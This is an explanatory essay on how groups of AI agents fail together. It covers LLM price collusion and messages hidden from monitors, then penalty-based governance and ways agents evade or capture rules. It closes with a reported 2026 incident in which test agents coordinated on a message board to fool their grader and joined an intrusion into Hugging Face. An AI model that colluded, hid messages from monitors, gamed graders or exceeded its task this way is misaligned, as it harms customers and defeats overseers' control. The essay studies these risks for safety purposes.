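Using models from different developers makes it less likely that agents will all fail together, but it did not reliably prevent collusion in Lee's markets. On average, mixed markets were about as collusive as uniform ones. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than uniform markets of the same models, because Gemini started with the highest prices and the others priced just below it. Gemini also earned less than Claude and DeepSeek in the same markets, so a regulator that fined whoever raised the price first would miss the sellers who gained the most.

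Agents can also collude in other ways. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin and colleagues (2024) let firms choose how much of two products to make. According to Lee, each firm withdrew from the product that the other could make more cheaply, though the two had not communicated.

Customers pay more whether or not the agents are colluding. Whether all of this is collusion in the legal sense is debatable, because antitrust law generally requires an agreement and these agents never made one. Some economists argue that simpler pricing algorithms can arrive at high prices merely because they haven't tried enough low ones. That explanation fits Fish and colleagues' agents less well, since they raised prices when their reasoning turned to price wars.

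Reading the messages agents send one another may not be enough to detect hidden communication. In a study that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 hid messages in ordinary-looking text, and an equally capable monitor missed them 26% of the time. The rate for GPT-3.5 was 18%.

### What if every agent were aligned with everyone?

Some people will object that these agents were never properly aligned, since an assistant that harms others to help its owner is acting wrongly. Some writers do use "alignment" more broadly to mean that a system does what is good, and an agent that cared about everyone would not defect.

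This is true in the prisoner's dilemma, and the agents don't have to care about everyone equally. Suppose each assistant values a gain to the other principal at w times the same gain to its own. If the other assistant cooperates, cooperating scores 6 + 6w and defecting scores 9. If the other defects, cooperating scores 9w and defecting scores 3 + 3w. Cooperating is better in both cases if w is more than one half. In the fishing example, a weight of 0.4 on the other crews would be enough to keep the boats in port. Sellers' agents that gave enough weight to their customers would also lower their prices.

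Agents that care about everyone can still disagree about what is best for everyone. Suppose eight boxes of hake are left, and a school that serves 300 meals and a hospital that serves 100 both need fish. One impartial agent thinks each institution should get four boxes. Another thinks every meal counts equally, so the school should get six and the hospital two. If the first agent buys for the hospital and the second for the school, they will try to buy ten boxes in total, two more than there are.

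Developers would have to settle such questions to build an impartial agent, and there is no neutral way to settle them. Hammond and colleagues note that the standard method of training a model on many people's preferences amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points based on its rank on each ballot. Other voting rules can pick a different winner from the same ballots, and some philosophers doubt that adding up preferences is the right approach.

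Impartial agents may also lack information. Suppose a hospital is one box short, and two agents that both want to help can't contact each other in time. If each sends a box with probability one half, there is a 1 in 4 chance that no box arrives and a 1 in 4 chance that two do. Communication solves this, because one agent can announce what it will do and the other has no reason to doubt it. The problem remains when there is no time to talk or agents have to keep information private.

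Conformity doesn't depend on selfishness either. De Marzo and colleagues' agents served no principals and had nothing to gain at one another's expense, but they still got stuck. An agent that wants to do the right thing even has good reason to consider others' opinions, though those opinions provide almost no evidence if they were copied rather than formed independently.

Shen and colleagues' experiment is the most direct test of the objection. Under its constitution, Claude should consider people other than the client, and single agents often did, sometimes by refusing the project. Teams of the same model were much less careful. The gap almost disappeared in two settings with Opus 4.5, so better training can help a great deal, but a developer would have to test the team to know whether it had.

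Selfish rivals can take advantage of an impartial agent, so its owner will probably switch to a more loyal one. Critch describes this kind of competitive pressure. Impartial agents are likely to stay rare in a market unless something protects them from being exploited, such as a rule that applies to everyone.

### From simulations to real markets

These experiments show that groups of aligned agents can fail, but they give little idea of how often this will happen in practice. A few words in the instructions changed the prices in Fish and colleagues' markets and how many opinions De Marzo and colleagues' groups could get stuck on. Companies write much longer instructions for their agents, and nobody knows whether these make failures more or less likely on average.

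Results from one model may also not apply to the next. The difference between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 is a reason not to treat the larger gap as typical of AI teams. The collusion results have held up better so far, perhaps because keeping prices high is part of doing a seller's job well. If so, more capable models would not stop colluding.

In real markets, unlike in the simulations, new sellers can also enter, customers can complain, and managers can overrule the software. Economists have found that collusion becomes harder with more sellers, and most of the experiments with pricing agents have only two. Conformity, however, may be worse in larger groups. De Marzo and colleagues tested groups of up to 500 agents and found that the majority's influence stayed the same or grew as groups got larger, while the agents' own leanings tended to weaken.

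The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from petrol stations in Germany, many of which began to use pricing algorithms in 2017. According to research that Hammond and colleagues cite, margins rose by 28% in places with two competing stations. Lee adds that, in the same research, margins rose only when both stations in a local market had adopted the software, so testing it at a single station would not have revealed this effect. Because the software was simpler than a language model, the research doesn't confirm how language models collude, but it does show that pricing programs can raise prices for real customers.

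## Can rules and sanctions make badly aligned agents behave well?

A pricing program that keeps petrol expensive is doing what its owner wants, so the owner has no reason to change the program's goals. Making overcharging cost the owner more than it earns would protect drivers even if the program weren't designed to consider their interests. People already rely on this kind of deterrent when they buy from strangers. A fish buyer rarely knows what the seller values, but the sale works because fraud is illegal and usually costs the seller more than it brings in.

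### Law before values

The economist Robin Hanson applied this reasoning to machines in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He had just been to a workshop where most of the experts agreed that future robots must have the right values. Hanson asked his readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. Few would choose by how a country's inhabitants answer surveys about values. Most would want to live near people they like, find cheap goods and a demand for their skills, and not have to fear theft or violence. Hanson thought people should choose robots by similar criteria, because what robots want matters little if they get it mainly by trading under a law that both sides accept.

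Hanson expected this to remain true when robots become vastly more capable than people. People will then have few skills to sell, so, like a pensioner choosing a country to retire in, they will mostly need the locals to respect their property. He thought people could prosper if robots kept the peace with them under the same law robots used among themselves. His reasoning was presumably that robots would not want to weaken a law that also protected their own property.

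If Hanson is right, the law only has to specify what counts as theft, fraud or violence. Nobody would have to write down everything people care about, which is the main difficulty in the single-optimizer view.

*Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) describes how rules could make badly aligned agents behave better. A property right doesn't make people less greedy, but it makes theft more expensive than trade, so greedy people trade. Chai proposes using this mechanism inside a single AI system, whose parts would compete for computing resources, but has not tested the idea. The mechanism is the same for separate agents in a market. Chai claims only that good institutions penalize misalignment and make it easier to detect and possible to correct.

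### Blocking an action or punishing it

The fish market can enforce its rules in two ways. The credit check is regimentation, since the software rejects any bid above the limit. Keeping the deposit of a buyer who fails to pay within a day is a sanction, a penalty applied after a rule is broken.

Regimentation works whatever the agent wants and however it weighs risks, provided that the agent has no way around the software. But the software must recognise a forbidden action before it happens. It can compare a bid with a credit record, but it can't detect collusion from one high price, because that price might be an honest mistake and the evidence of collusion is a pattern over many rounds. Regimentation also allows no exceptions, so a hospital's agent can't exceed its credit even when patients would otherwise go without a meal.

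A sanction can respond to a pattern of behaviour, and it leaves the agent free to choose whether to comply. But as Pierucci and colleagues point out, someone has to monitor behaviour, decide whether a violation occurred and impose the penalty. Many penalties also work by making actions impossible. For example, a market can punish a cheating seller by suspending it, which blocks all its sales for a while.

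### When a penalty deters

Suppose a seller's agent can earn an extra 10 euros by labelling old hake as fresh. Inspectors catch one in five such boxes and fine the seller 60 euros. The seller keeps the 10 euros either way. On average, a false label then brings:

10 − 0.2 × 60 = −2 euros

An agent that cares only about its owner's income will label the fish honestly, although it would cheat if nobody checked. More generally, if G is the gain from breaking a rule, p the probability of detection and S the penalty, a self-interested agent complies when:

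p × S > G

With a fine of 60, the chance of detection has to exceed 1 in 6 for compliance to be the better choice. If the chance is 1 in 5, the fine has to exceed 50. The same calculation applies to the prisoner's dilemma, where a fine above 3 makes cooperation the better choice if the market catches every defection. If it catches only 1 in 5, the fine has to exceed 15.

This assumes that inspectors never fine an honest seller. If they do so with probability q, honesty has a cost too, and the condition becomes:

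(p − q) × S > G

The table applies it to the false label, which is worth 10 euros.

| Chance of fining a cheat | Chance of fining an honest seller | Fine | Extra fines a cheat expects | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 60 | 12 | Labels honestly |
| 0.15 | 0 | 60 | 9 | Cheats |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 60 | 9 | Cheats |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 80 | 12 | Labels honestly |

Stricter inspections therefore don't help if they catch honest sellers as often as they catch additional cheats.

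Pierucci and colleagues state the condition for firms that meet repeatedly, but their G is the extra profit from one round of collusion, while their p is the chance that the evidence triggers a penalty within a monitoring window. The gain and the penalty have to cover the same period. If the window covers five rounds, a colluding firm collects the extra profit five times. With the numbers above, it would gain 50 and expect to lose 12, so it would collude.

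### The governance graph

Pierucci and colleagues want to build such penalties into the software that surrounds AI agents. Their proposal, the governance graph, has several parts:

- **The graph** lists the standings an agent can have and the permitted moves between them. In one version, an agent goes from active to warning, then to fined, then to suspended. Each standing determines which actions are open to the agent. Each move has a trigger and a waiting period before it can happen again. Other moves lead back to active, so a punished agent has a reason to improve.
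- **The manifest** is a public file that states the rules in a form that software can read. Each rule specifies who it applies to, whether an action is required, permitted or forbidden, what the action is, under what conditions the rule applies and what happens otherwise. For example, "a seller must not label hake as fresh if it is more than two days old, or else it receives a warning."
- **The Oracle** is a program that compares public records with the manifest and opens a case when it finds evidence of a violation.
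- **The Controller** is a program that changes an agent's standing and applies the penalty. It can make only the moves that the manifest lists.
- **The log** records every case and penalty, and nobody is supposed to be able to delete an entry.

A written instruction to a model has most of the parts of a rule but no penalty for breaking it. Pierucci and colleagues argue that this is why models override instructions under pressure.

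The designer has to decide how many standings to include. The simplest graph has two, active and suspended. An agent can easily predict what will happen to it, but a slightly odd price brings the same punishment as systematic manipulation. Cautious agents may then avoid lawful prices that look unusual, while aggressive ones accept occasional suspensions. The version with four standings can respond in proportion, but the designer has to get at least 18 settings right.

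Pierucci and colleagues also argue that checking a graph is easier than checking the agents. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, any of which might behave badly, whereas the designer has to check the graph only once and then track each agent's standing. This underestimates the work, because the designer must also confirm that the penalties exceed what agents can gain by breaking the rules, and that gain can grow with the number of agents. A seller that gives short weight gains the same amount however many other sellers there are, but a group of sellers that controls the whole market can gain far more by fixing prices than two sellers among twenty. The designer would therefore have to check the graph again as the population changes.

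### Fines in a simulated market

In a companion experiment, Pierucci and colleagues tested the graph on the simulated market in which Lin and colleagues had seen language models divide products among themselves. It is a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises.

In Lin and colleagues' version, each of the two firms can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, with the costs reversed for its rival, and each product's price is 100 minus half its total output. If both firms sell both products and each chooses its most profitable output given the other's, each earns about 1,444 per round. If each sells only its cheaper product, it earns 1,800, and customers pay 70 instead of 63. If one firm sells both products while its rival sticks to its cheaper one, the first earns 2,000 and the rival earns 1,200, so the firms face a prisoner's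 dilemma.

Pierucci and colleagues ran this market under three conditions:

- **No governance.** The models had instructions to maximise their firm's long-run profit.
- **Written principles.** Each model also saw a notice that prohibited collusion, dividing the market and holding back output. It warned that someone might monitor their decisions, but nothing happened to firms that ignored it.
- **Enforced rules.** The Oracle looked for signs such as one firm dominating a product, using fixed numerical thresholds and no language model. Firms received warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension during which they could produce nothing. Two clean rounds earned a credit that a firm could use to reduce its fines. In every round, each firm saw its own standing, its rival's, and advice on how to recover.

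The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs. Each condition had 90 runs. Pierucci and colleagues graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). The grade measures how much the firms specialised, and how much one firm dominated each product, compared with competition.

| | No governance | Written principles | Enforced rules |
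|---|---|---|---|
| **Average grade** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| **Runs with strong or severe collusion** | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| **Runs with severe collusion** | 50% | 44% | 6% |

Enforced rules reduced the average grade in all six pairings. Written principles made little difference overall, but their effect depended on the model. They lowered the grade from 3.20 to 2.40 with two Grok firms and raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 with two GPT-5 Mini firms.

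The threat of penalties did not make the firms obey the rules from the start. Over the 90 runs with enforced rules, the software issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine runs had none of these. A mild fine may have been too small to deter collusion. On Lin and colleagues' numbers, dividing the market adds about 356 to each firm's profit per round. A fine of 35% of one round's profit of 1,800 costs 630, so collusion is profitable unless a firm expects to be caught at least 56% of the time. If the fine takes the whole round's profit, that threshold falls to about 20%. Pierucci and colleagues did not estimate the probability of detection or the expected loss, so the experiment doesn't show whether their deterrence condition held.

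The study by Pierucci and colleagues also doesn't separate the effect of the fines from the effect of the advice. Firms under enforced rules received a new notice every round with specific instructions, such as to diversify across products, while the written principles stayed the same. No condition included the notices without the fines. The researchers also compared several sets of penalties before choosing one, but tested only one version of the principles.

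The grade also depends on the same signs that the Oracle watches, so a firm could learn to keep those numbers low while keeping prices high. For example, the rules let a firm recover its standing while one firm's dominance of a product stays below a threshold. In a market of two, that threshold allows a share of up to 77%, compared with 64% under competition by Lin and colleagues' figures. Two firms could also sell equal amounts of both products and tacitly agree to produce little of either. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds. Their main results measure who sold what but not what customers paid. The firms' total profit did fall, from 79,829 to 66,815, but fines account for part of the fall.

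The experiment provides good evidence that penalties change the behaviour of profit-seeking models when instructions alone do not. It provides less evidence that customers were better off, and it involved only two firms, which could not leave the market or talk to each other.

### Dividing what agents know

An institution can also make misconduct harder by controlling what each agent knows. In many firms, the person who orders goods can't also approve the payment, and neither keeps the delivery records. An employee who wants to pay for goods that never arrived needs help from at least one other person.

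*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) applies the same principle to a team of AI agents that writes documents. An agent called the Composer drafts a text from a set of sources. The Corroborator checks every claim against the sources and returns the draft to the Composer if any claim lacks support. Otherwise the draft goes to the Critic, which sees only the draft and the assignment and scores it from 0 to 100. A draft needs 85 to pass. The Critic has no access to the sources because a reader who knows that the evidence exists may not notice that the draft fails to present it.

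The restriction on the Critic is an example of regimentation. The Critic lacks the software function that opens the sources, so it cannot look at them even if someone persuades or instructs it to. By contrast, a bank's advisers can disobey an order not to pass information to its traders.

Across 474 projects, the Corroborator checked 733 documents and judged that 52% contained at least one unsupported claim. In 98 projects with full review records, the Critic's score rose by about 25 points between the first and last drafts. Finished projects cost 29 cents on average.

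In one project, the Composer had the impossible task of summarising the themes of a body of research from only a list of search results with titles, authors and snippets. In the first draft, it made up the themes, and the Corroborator rejected the draft. In the second, it asked for clarification and offered nothing to review. The third was an accurate list of the papers, which the Critic gave 28 because the assignment asked for more. In the fourth, the Composer refused to invent a summary, though no instruction had told it to refuse, and proposed four alternatives. The Critic gave this draft 85.

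These results are weaker than they look. Waites didn't compare the team with a single agent or a differently organised team, so the study doesn't show how much the division of information contributed. The Corroborator rejected about half of the documents, but that doesn't show it rejected the right ones, since random rejection could produce the same rate. The Critic's rising scores show only that the drafts increasingly satisfied the Critic, and no panel of people checked its judgement. All the agents ran on Claude 4.5 models, so they may have shared blind spots that separate roles can't remove. The system also wrote the paper about itself, under Waites's direction, and had read about institutional design before it produced the refusal. Waites reports that an earlier project showed a similar progression without this reading.

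The Composer also had nothing to gain from making things up. The project therefore tested whether an institution can correct an unreliable agent, which is easier than restraining one that benefits from deception. A deceptive Composer could, for example, tailor its text to satisfy the Critic, because it controls everything the Critic sees except the assignment.

### Agents that can be copied or replaced

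Deterrence works only if someone can see violations, the offender keeps the same identity, the penalty matters to it, and the enforcer is stronger than the offender. Human law has the same requirements, but each is harder to meet when agents can be copied or replaced.

**Seeing violations.** Suppose the market limits each buyer to ten boxes when hake is scarce. An owner who runs five copies of her agent can buy fifty boxes while each copy obeys the limit. The market's operators can notice this violation only if they know who owns each agent.

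Detection also has to be unpredictable. If inspectors come every Monday in a five-day week, the average probability of detection is 0.2. But an agent that knows the schedule will label fish honestly on Mondays and cheat on the other four days, earning 40 euros a week without a fine. The agent's choice depends on its own estimate of p when it acts. Copies can find such patterns faster than one seller could, because each can try something different and share the result. Random inspections would remove the pattern.

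In the governance graph, a first violation brings only a warning. An agent that can return under a new name after each warning will never pay a fine, however high the fines are. This could not happen in the simulated Cournot market because the two firms were fixed.

The market could require each newcomer to pay a deposit of 60 euros, which it keeps if the newcomer cheats. The expected loss is then 12 euros whether the name is new or old, although the deposit also keeps out honest sellers who can't afford it. Tomašev and colleagues propose lasting cryptographic identities, which let an agent prove that it holds the same secret key as before. A key can't show that its owner has no other keys, so the market would still have to connect each key to a legally identified person.

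An owner can change the model behind her agent but keep the agent's name and good record, which then describes the old model. A fine still works if the owner pays it, because she chooses the next model.

A fine deters an agent only if its goals give it a reason to avoid the fine. The firms in the Cournot market had instructions to maximise profit, so fines gave them a direct reason not to collude. An agent whose only goal is to win the box would ignore a fine of 60 euros or 6,000. Suspension would give that agent a reason to behave, but not if another copy with the same goal could take its place the next day. An agent due for replacement tomorrow also has little reason to fear a suspension next week.

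Penalties are also limited by what the offender can pay. A seller with 30 euros left can't pay a fine of 60, so its expected penalty is only 6 euros and cheating is profitable. The same applies to companies that cause serious harm, since no company can pay for a catastrophe. Hanson later suggested liability rules for the risk that an AI system rapidly becomes powerful, according to the blog Bayesian Investor. The blog proposes requiring the most ambitious AI laboratories to carry insurance against roughly $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. A laboratory would then pay for the risk through its premiums before any harm occurred, and it can change the model. This would deter carelessness up to the insured amount, but it would have no direct effect on the AI system, which doesn't pay the premiums.

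Sanctions require an enforcer stronger than the agents it punishes. In the Cournot experiment, the software that ran the market also deducted the fines, so the firms could not refuse to pay. A fish auctioneer can suspend one dishonest buyer because others will buy the fish. But if a thousand copies of one model place most of the bids and all of them cheat, suspending them would leave the crews with unsold hake. The auctioneer may decide not to, and agents that expect this have no reason to comply. An agent that can alter the inspection records or cancel its own fine can avoid punishment altogether.

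A commenter on Hanson's post made the related argument that fair markets have existed only where something stopped the most powerful from cheating, and that this would require many AI systems that compete with and check one another. By this argument, Hanson's pensioner is safe only if the locals who would rob her have stronger neighbours who would stop them.

### Where the penalties stop

Even if a market meets all four requirements, an agent that obeys only because of penalties is safe only where penalties are enforced. The agent that labels hake honestly at the auction will cheat in a private sale that nobody inspects. More capable agents are likely to find more of these opportunities.

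A defender of institutions can reply that this is true of people too. Many shop customers would steal if they couldn't be caught, but societies manage with locks, receipts and courts. Chai accepts that no institution eliminates self-interest, and a society doesn't need perfect compliance to be a decent place to live.

People obey the law partly for reasons other than penalties. Pierucci and colleagues point to moral commitments, emotions and concern for reputation, and note that AI systems may lack reliable equivalents. They conclude that only formal penalties can make AI systems follow rules, which makes institutions more necessary. Relying on penalties alone also makes institutions less likely to succeed. Hanson's evidence comes from societies in which most people would not rob a pensioner even if they could, so we can't use it to judge how well law works on agents without such scruples.

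Scruples are easy to add to the condition. Suppose an agent counts cheating as a cost of c euros even when nobody notices. It complies when:

p × S + c > G

If cheating gains an agent 10 and the fine is 60, an agent without scruples stays honest only if the chance of being caught is above 17%. For an agent whose aversion to cheating is equivalent to a loss of 4, a chance above 10% is enough. When nobody checks, an agent stays honest only if its aversion is greater than 10. Values therefore reduce how much enforcement a market needs, and where there is no enforcement they are the only protection.

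Hanson's proposal partly depends on this, since he wants robots to be "law-abiding", and a robot that respects the law when it could get away with breaking it has a value of its own. Another reader of his post asked why builders who could give robots this value would not give them others as well. One answer is that respect for the law may be easier to specify and check than concern for human welfare, because the law is already written down. In response to a similar idea, a commenter on the post *Learning societal values from law as part of an AGI* wrote that an AI system could understand perfectly well what people want and still not care. The commenter added that laws differ between countries and are not always just.

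An AI system that shared people's goals would serve them much better than a law-abiding stranger would. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, compares what a person gains by trading with the world economy to what she would gain if it wanted above all to please her. The difference is a good reason to prefer shared values where builders can achieve them, but it isn't a reason to reject laws for agents whose values nobody can verify.

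The comparison with people is weakest when the agents are copies of one model. Human sellers differ in their scruples, so only some of them cheat when inspectors neglect part of the market. Copies of an unscrupulous model may all cheat there at once.

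## What happens when agents can break or rewrite the rules?

A fine of 60 euros deters a dishonest fish seller only if the seller can't affect the inspection or the fine. The degree of alignment rests on a similar assumption, since agents in Sierra and colleagues' model can change the world only by following the rules. This assumption fits a buyer who can only click a button on the auction's website, but not an agent that can write software, contact the inspectors or help to revise the rules.

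In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Hurwicz (2007) distinguished the game that rule-makers want people to play from the "true game" that people actually play, which includes every feasible action, legal or illegal. Enforcement succeeds if the illegal actions are less attractive than the legal ones.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a fine of 4 for every defection makes cooperating the better choice. Suppose players can also defect and erase the record of it, at a cost of 1. A player who does this gets 8 if the opponent cooperates and 2 if the opponent defects. Either way, that is more than the player would get by cooperating or defecting openly. Both players therefore defect, erase the record and end up with 2 each, whereas they would have had 3 each without any fine.

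### Five ways around a rule

An agent that dislikes a rule can do more than obey it or break it openly:

| Move | Example in the fish market | Does it break a rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Evading detection | A seller hides a few old hake in each box of fresh ones, so that inspectors rarely notice. | Yes |
| Acting outside the system | A buyer changes the credit records directly, or buys from the boats before the auction opens. | Usually |
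| Influencing enforcers | A seller pays an inspector, threatens him or sends him misleading evidence. | Usually |
| Changing norms by legitimate procedure | A seller persuades the members to vote for a looser definition of "fresh". | No |
| Building a rival institution | A seller opens another auction with its own rules and draws the trade away. | Usually not |

A fine can't deter a seller from winning a vote or opening a competing auction, because neither is an offence. The market shouldn't simply forbid these actions, because members need to be able to replace bad rules, and an auctioneer has more reason to be fair when sellers can leave. These freedoms become dangerous when one participant can win any vote or take all the trade.

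Institutional capture occurs when participants gain control of the institution that should govern them. A captured market may look the same as before, with the same auctioneer, inspectors and votes.

### When breaking the rule pays

In the earlier example, a false label earns a seller 10 euros but brings an expected fine of 12, so the seller does better on average by being honest. The table shows how this changes if the agent can affect enforcement.

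| What the agent can do | Chance of detection | Fine | Cost of influence | Result of a false label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 60 | 0 | 10 − 12 = −2 |
| Halve the chance of detection | 0.1 | 60 | 0 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Pay to have the fine cut | 0.2 | 20 | 3 | 10 − 4 − 3 = 3 |
| Both | 0.1 | 20 | 3 | 10 − 2 − 3 = 5 |

Let p′ be the chance of detection and S′ the fine after the agent has done what it can to lower them, and let k be what those efforts cost. The agent complies when:

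p′ × S′ + k > G

G is again the gain from breaking the rule. The market sets the official fine and the number of inspections, but p′, S′ and k also depend on the agent's abilities, and a more capable agent can lower all three.

The market could respond to better evasion by doubling the fine to 120 euros, which restores the expected loss of 12 when the chance of detection is 0.1. This works against an agent that can only hide. An agent that can pay 3 euros to have any fine cut to 20 will still earn 5, however high the official fine is. A higher fine also makes that reduction more valuable. At a detection rate of 0.2, cutting a fine of 60 to 20 is worth 8 euros to the agent, and cutting a fine of 120 to 20 is worth 20. A market whose inspectors accept bribes should therefore make bribery harder before it raises its fines.

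The seller can also spread the cost of influence over many violations. If one payment of 3 euros buys lower fines for 100 boxes, the seller earns 100 × (10 − 4) − 3 = 597 euros. Changing the rule can be even more profitable. Suppose a campaign to redefine "fresh" costs 500 euros and makes 100 dishonest labels a year legal. The seller then earns 1,000 euros a year from those labels and no longer risks a fine for them.

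### Who guards the guardians?

The market could hire a supervisor to catch inspectors who take bribes, but a seller could bribe the supervisor too. Hurwicz took this problem from the Roman poet Juvenal, who asked who would guard the guards a husband sets over his wife. If every guard needs another guard, no finite number of guards is enough.

Hurwicz thought this too pessimistic and described several ways to end the chain:

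- **Physical barriers.** Some car parks have devices that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. Some tribes in what is now Washington state left offenders on an island without a boat, too far out to swim ashore.
- **People who won't take bribes.** Hurwicz called them intervenors. Their ethics rule out corruption, and they have enough power or respect to discourage it in others.
- **Voters.** Citizens can remove an elected supervisor who tolerates corrupt officials.
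- **Ambition.** In one of his examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors. Higher judicial officials set up a sting operation, which advanced their own careers.
- **A circle.** One guard watches the treasure, a second watches the first, and a third watches the second. The first guard also watches the third.

Each of these can fail against a capable agent. A barrier works only until the agent finds a way past it. Voters can act only if they learn about the corruption, and the agent may influence what they hear. Ambitious officials will protect a seller who can do more for their careers than a successful prosecution would. The circle works, as Hurwicz noted, only if watching a guard makes him honest, and the guards have nothing to fear from one another if all three agree to share the treasure.

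Intervenors are harder to defeat because they don't act for gain. But an institution whose enforcers are AI systems would need some of those systems to have good values. Its builders would have to instil and verify those values, which is also the main problem in the single-optimizer view.

Hurwicz also accepted that some rules can't work in some populations. His example was Prohibition in the United States, which nobody ever enforced effectively. Rules that work among ordinary fish buyers may likewise fail once one buyer can deceive every inspector.

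### Law as a shared expectation

In VoxDev's *The republic of beliefs* (2019), a video about his book of the same name, the economist Kaushik Basu describes laws as nothing but ink on paper. A new law doesn't give anyone new abilities. A police officer could have arrested people before it passed, and a judge can ignore it afterwards. If we count officers and judges among the players, the law changes only what the players expect of one another, which can move them from one equilibrium to another that was already possible.

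Suppose the auctioneer suspends a seller for cheating. A buyer could still buy from him privately and save 2 euros a box. If the crews honour the suspension, they will refuse to deal with anyone who buys from him, which would cost her 5. She would lose 3 overall, so she doesn't buy from him. If nobody else honours the suspension, she gains 2 by buying from him. Both situations are stable, and the auctioneer's announcement matters only because it leads everyone to expect others to honour the suspension.

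On this account, an agent can also defeat a rule by convincing enough buyers that the others have stopped obeying the auctioneer, without having to overpower him. Hurwicz similarly wrote that a normally law-abiding player may not gain by obeying the law if everyone else breaks it.

But it also explains how an institution can restrain someone stronger than any of its officials. The auctioneer doesn't need to be stronger than the cheating seller, because the seller needs customers and the customers act together in refusing to buy. An agent is vulnerable to the same kind of refusal if it needs other people's trade, electricity or labour, but not if it can get everything it needs alone.

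Shared expectations also take time to form. Basu argued that the power of a republic lies in "the beliefs and expectations of ordinary people", in a passage that appears in The Kathmandu Post's *The game of policymaking* (2019). He thought such beliefs can take a very long time to establish, because people have to believe in the law and also believe that others do. AI agents may form such beliefs faster.

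### Agents that revise their own rules

Some researchers want agents to take part in changing the rules. They often draw on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation water. Ostrom and her co-authors argued that a group can enforce its own rules through mutual monitoring, without an outside ruler. She also distinguished three levels of rules:

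| Level | What the rules settle | Example in the fish market |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Everyday behaviour | Hake more than two days old isn't fresh. |
| Collective-choice | How members change the everyday rules | A two-thirds vote can change the definition of "fresh". |
| Constitutional | Who has authority over these decisions | Only the crews and registered buyers have a vote. |

In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) applies these ideas to populations of AI agents. He would let agents decide how to pursue their tasks, while people keep authority over the group's purposes and which risks are acceptable. His main example is a scientific journal run by and for AI researchers. Agents could earn the right to make editorial decisions by performing well. The journal would record each decision and the reasons for it, and independent appeals could overturn it.

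Törnberg warns that these safeguards can become a means of capture. For example, promotion based on past performance can concentrate power among established evaluators, and appeals can repeat the original bias unless they are truly independent.

A member far more capable than the rest makes this problem worse. If authority depends on performance, the most capable agent will accumulate it even without cheating. Törnberg's record of decisions can expose an editor who favours one laboratory, but it will be less useful against an editor who can give a convincing reason for every decision. The people in Ostrom's communities could usually tell when a neighbour was taking too much water. We can't assume that members of a mixed society will be able to monitor their most capable member as well.

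Constitutional rules can prevent the simplest kinds of capture. If the market had 100 crews and gave every registered agent a vote, an owner could register 200 agents and control 200 of the 300 votes, exactly two-thirds. Giving votes to identified people or companies instead would prevent this, but one model could still influence every vote if all the crews ask it for advice before they decide.

Another option is to divide the powers among agents. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a system in which some agents write the rules for a task, others carry it out, and others judge the result before anyone acts on it, so that no agent can judge its own work by its own rules. The proposal comes from the foundation behind the platform it describes and has not been peer reviewed, and its case study exists only as a design. Dividing the powers makes capture harder because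 an agent has to gain influence over several bodies instead of one, but it is less useful if the agents in all of them have the same goals.

### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026, a group of AI agents built an institution that nobody had designed. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for each other.

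Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what followed. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third is chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research. On the evening of 8 July, one agent posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the incident were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

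The agents soon developed roles. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer became the main coordinator. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator.

The agents also developed norms. An agent could own a piece of shared work, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, an agent wanted to replace a missing file that belonged to a teammate who had stopped responding. It looked up how others had handled a similar emergency, announced a countdown, and acted only when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. But other agents ignored requests to hold off, and one gave others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan before going ahead.

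Some norms spread by imitation. One agent created a personal mailbox that nobody used. Hours later, another agent independently had the same idea, and other agents adopted its version. After an agent accidentally impersonated another, several began signing important messages with cryptographic keys. A later group of agents found the board and adopted signing too, so the norm outlasted the agents that introduced it.

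Many agents also took risks for the group. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left and asked them to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. When one recruit tried to delay, another agent told it that the results would "save hundreds", and the recruit appears to have gone ahead.

The board's main purpose was to fool the program that graded the agents. The agents had quickly found a shortcut to the correct answers, but they believed the grader would read the records of their work and disqualify them. To learn how the grader worked, about 700 of them joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the intrusion took part.

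In fact, OpenAI's grader did not read those records, and the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting the shortcut answers. This fits Basu's account, because their behaviour depended on the enforcement they expected. The expected penalty deterred them from submitting those answers, but instead of giving up on cheating, they looked for a way to avoid the penalty and did far more harm. Deterrence can backfire like this if evasion looks easier than compliance.

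Many of the agents recognised that the intrusion was outside their task. One noted this, added that its peers were taking part in the intrusion, and continued. One agent declined to take part, and another stopped short of actions that could have disrupted the company's machines. The board sometimes restrained agents. In one case, an agent asked permission to email the owner of a private dataset, a second agent vetoed this as manipulation, and the first obeyed.

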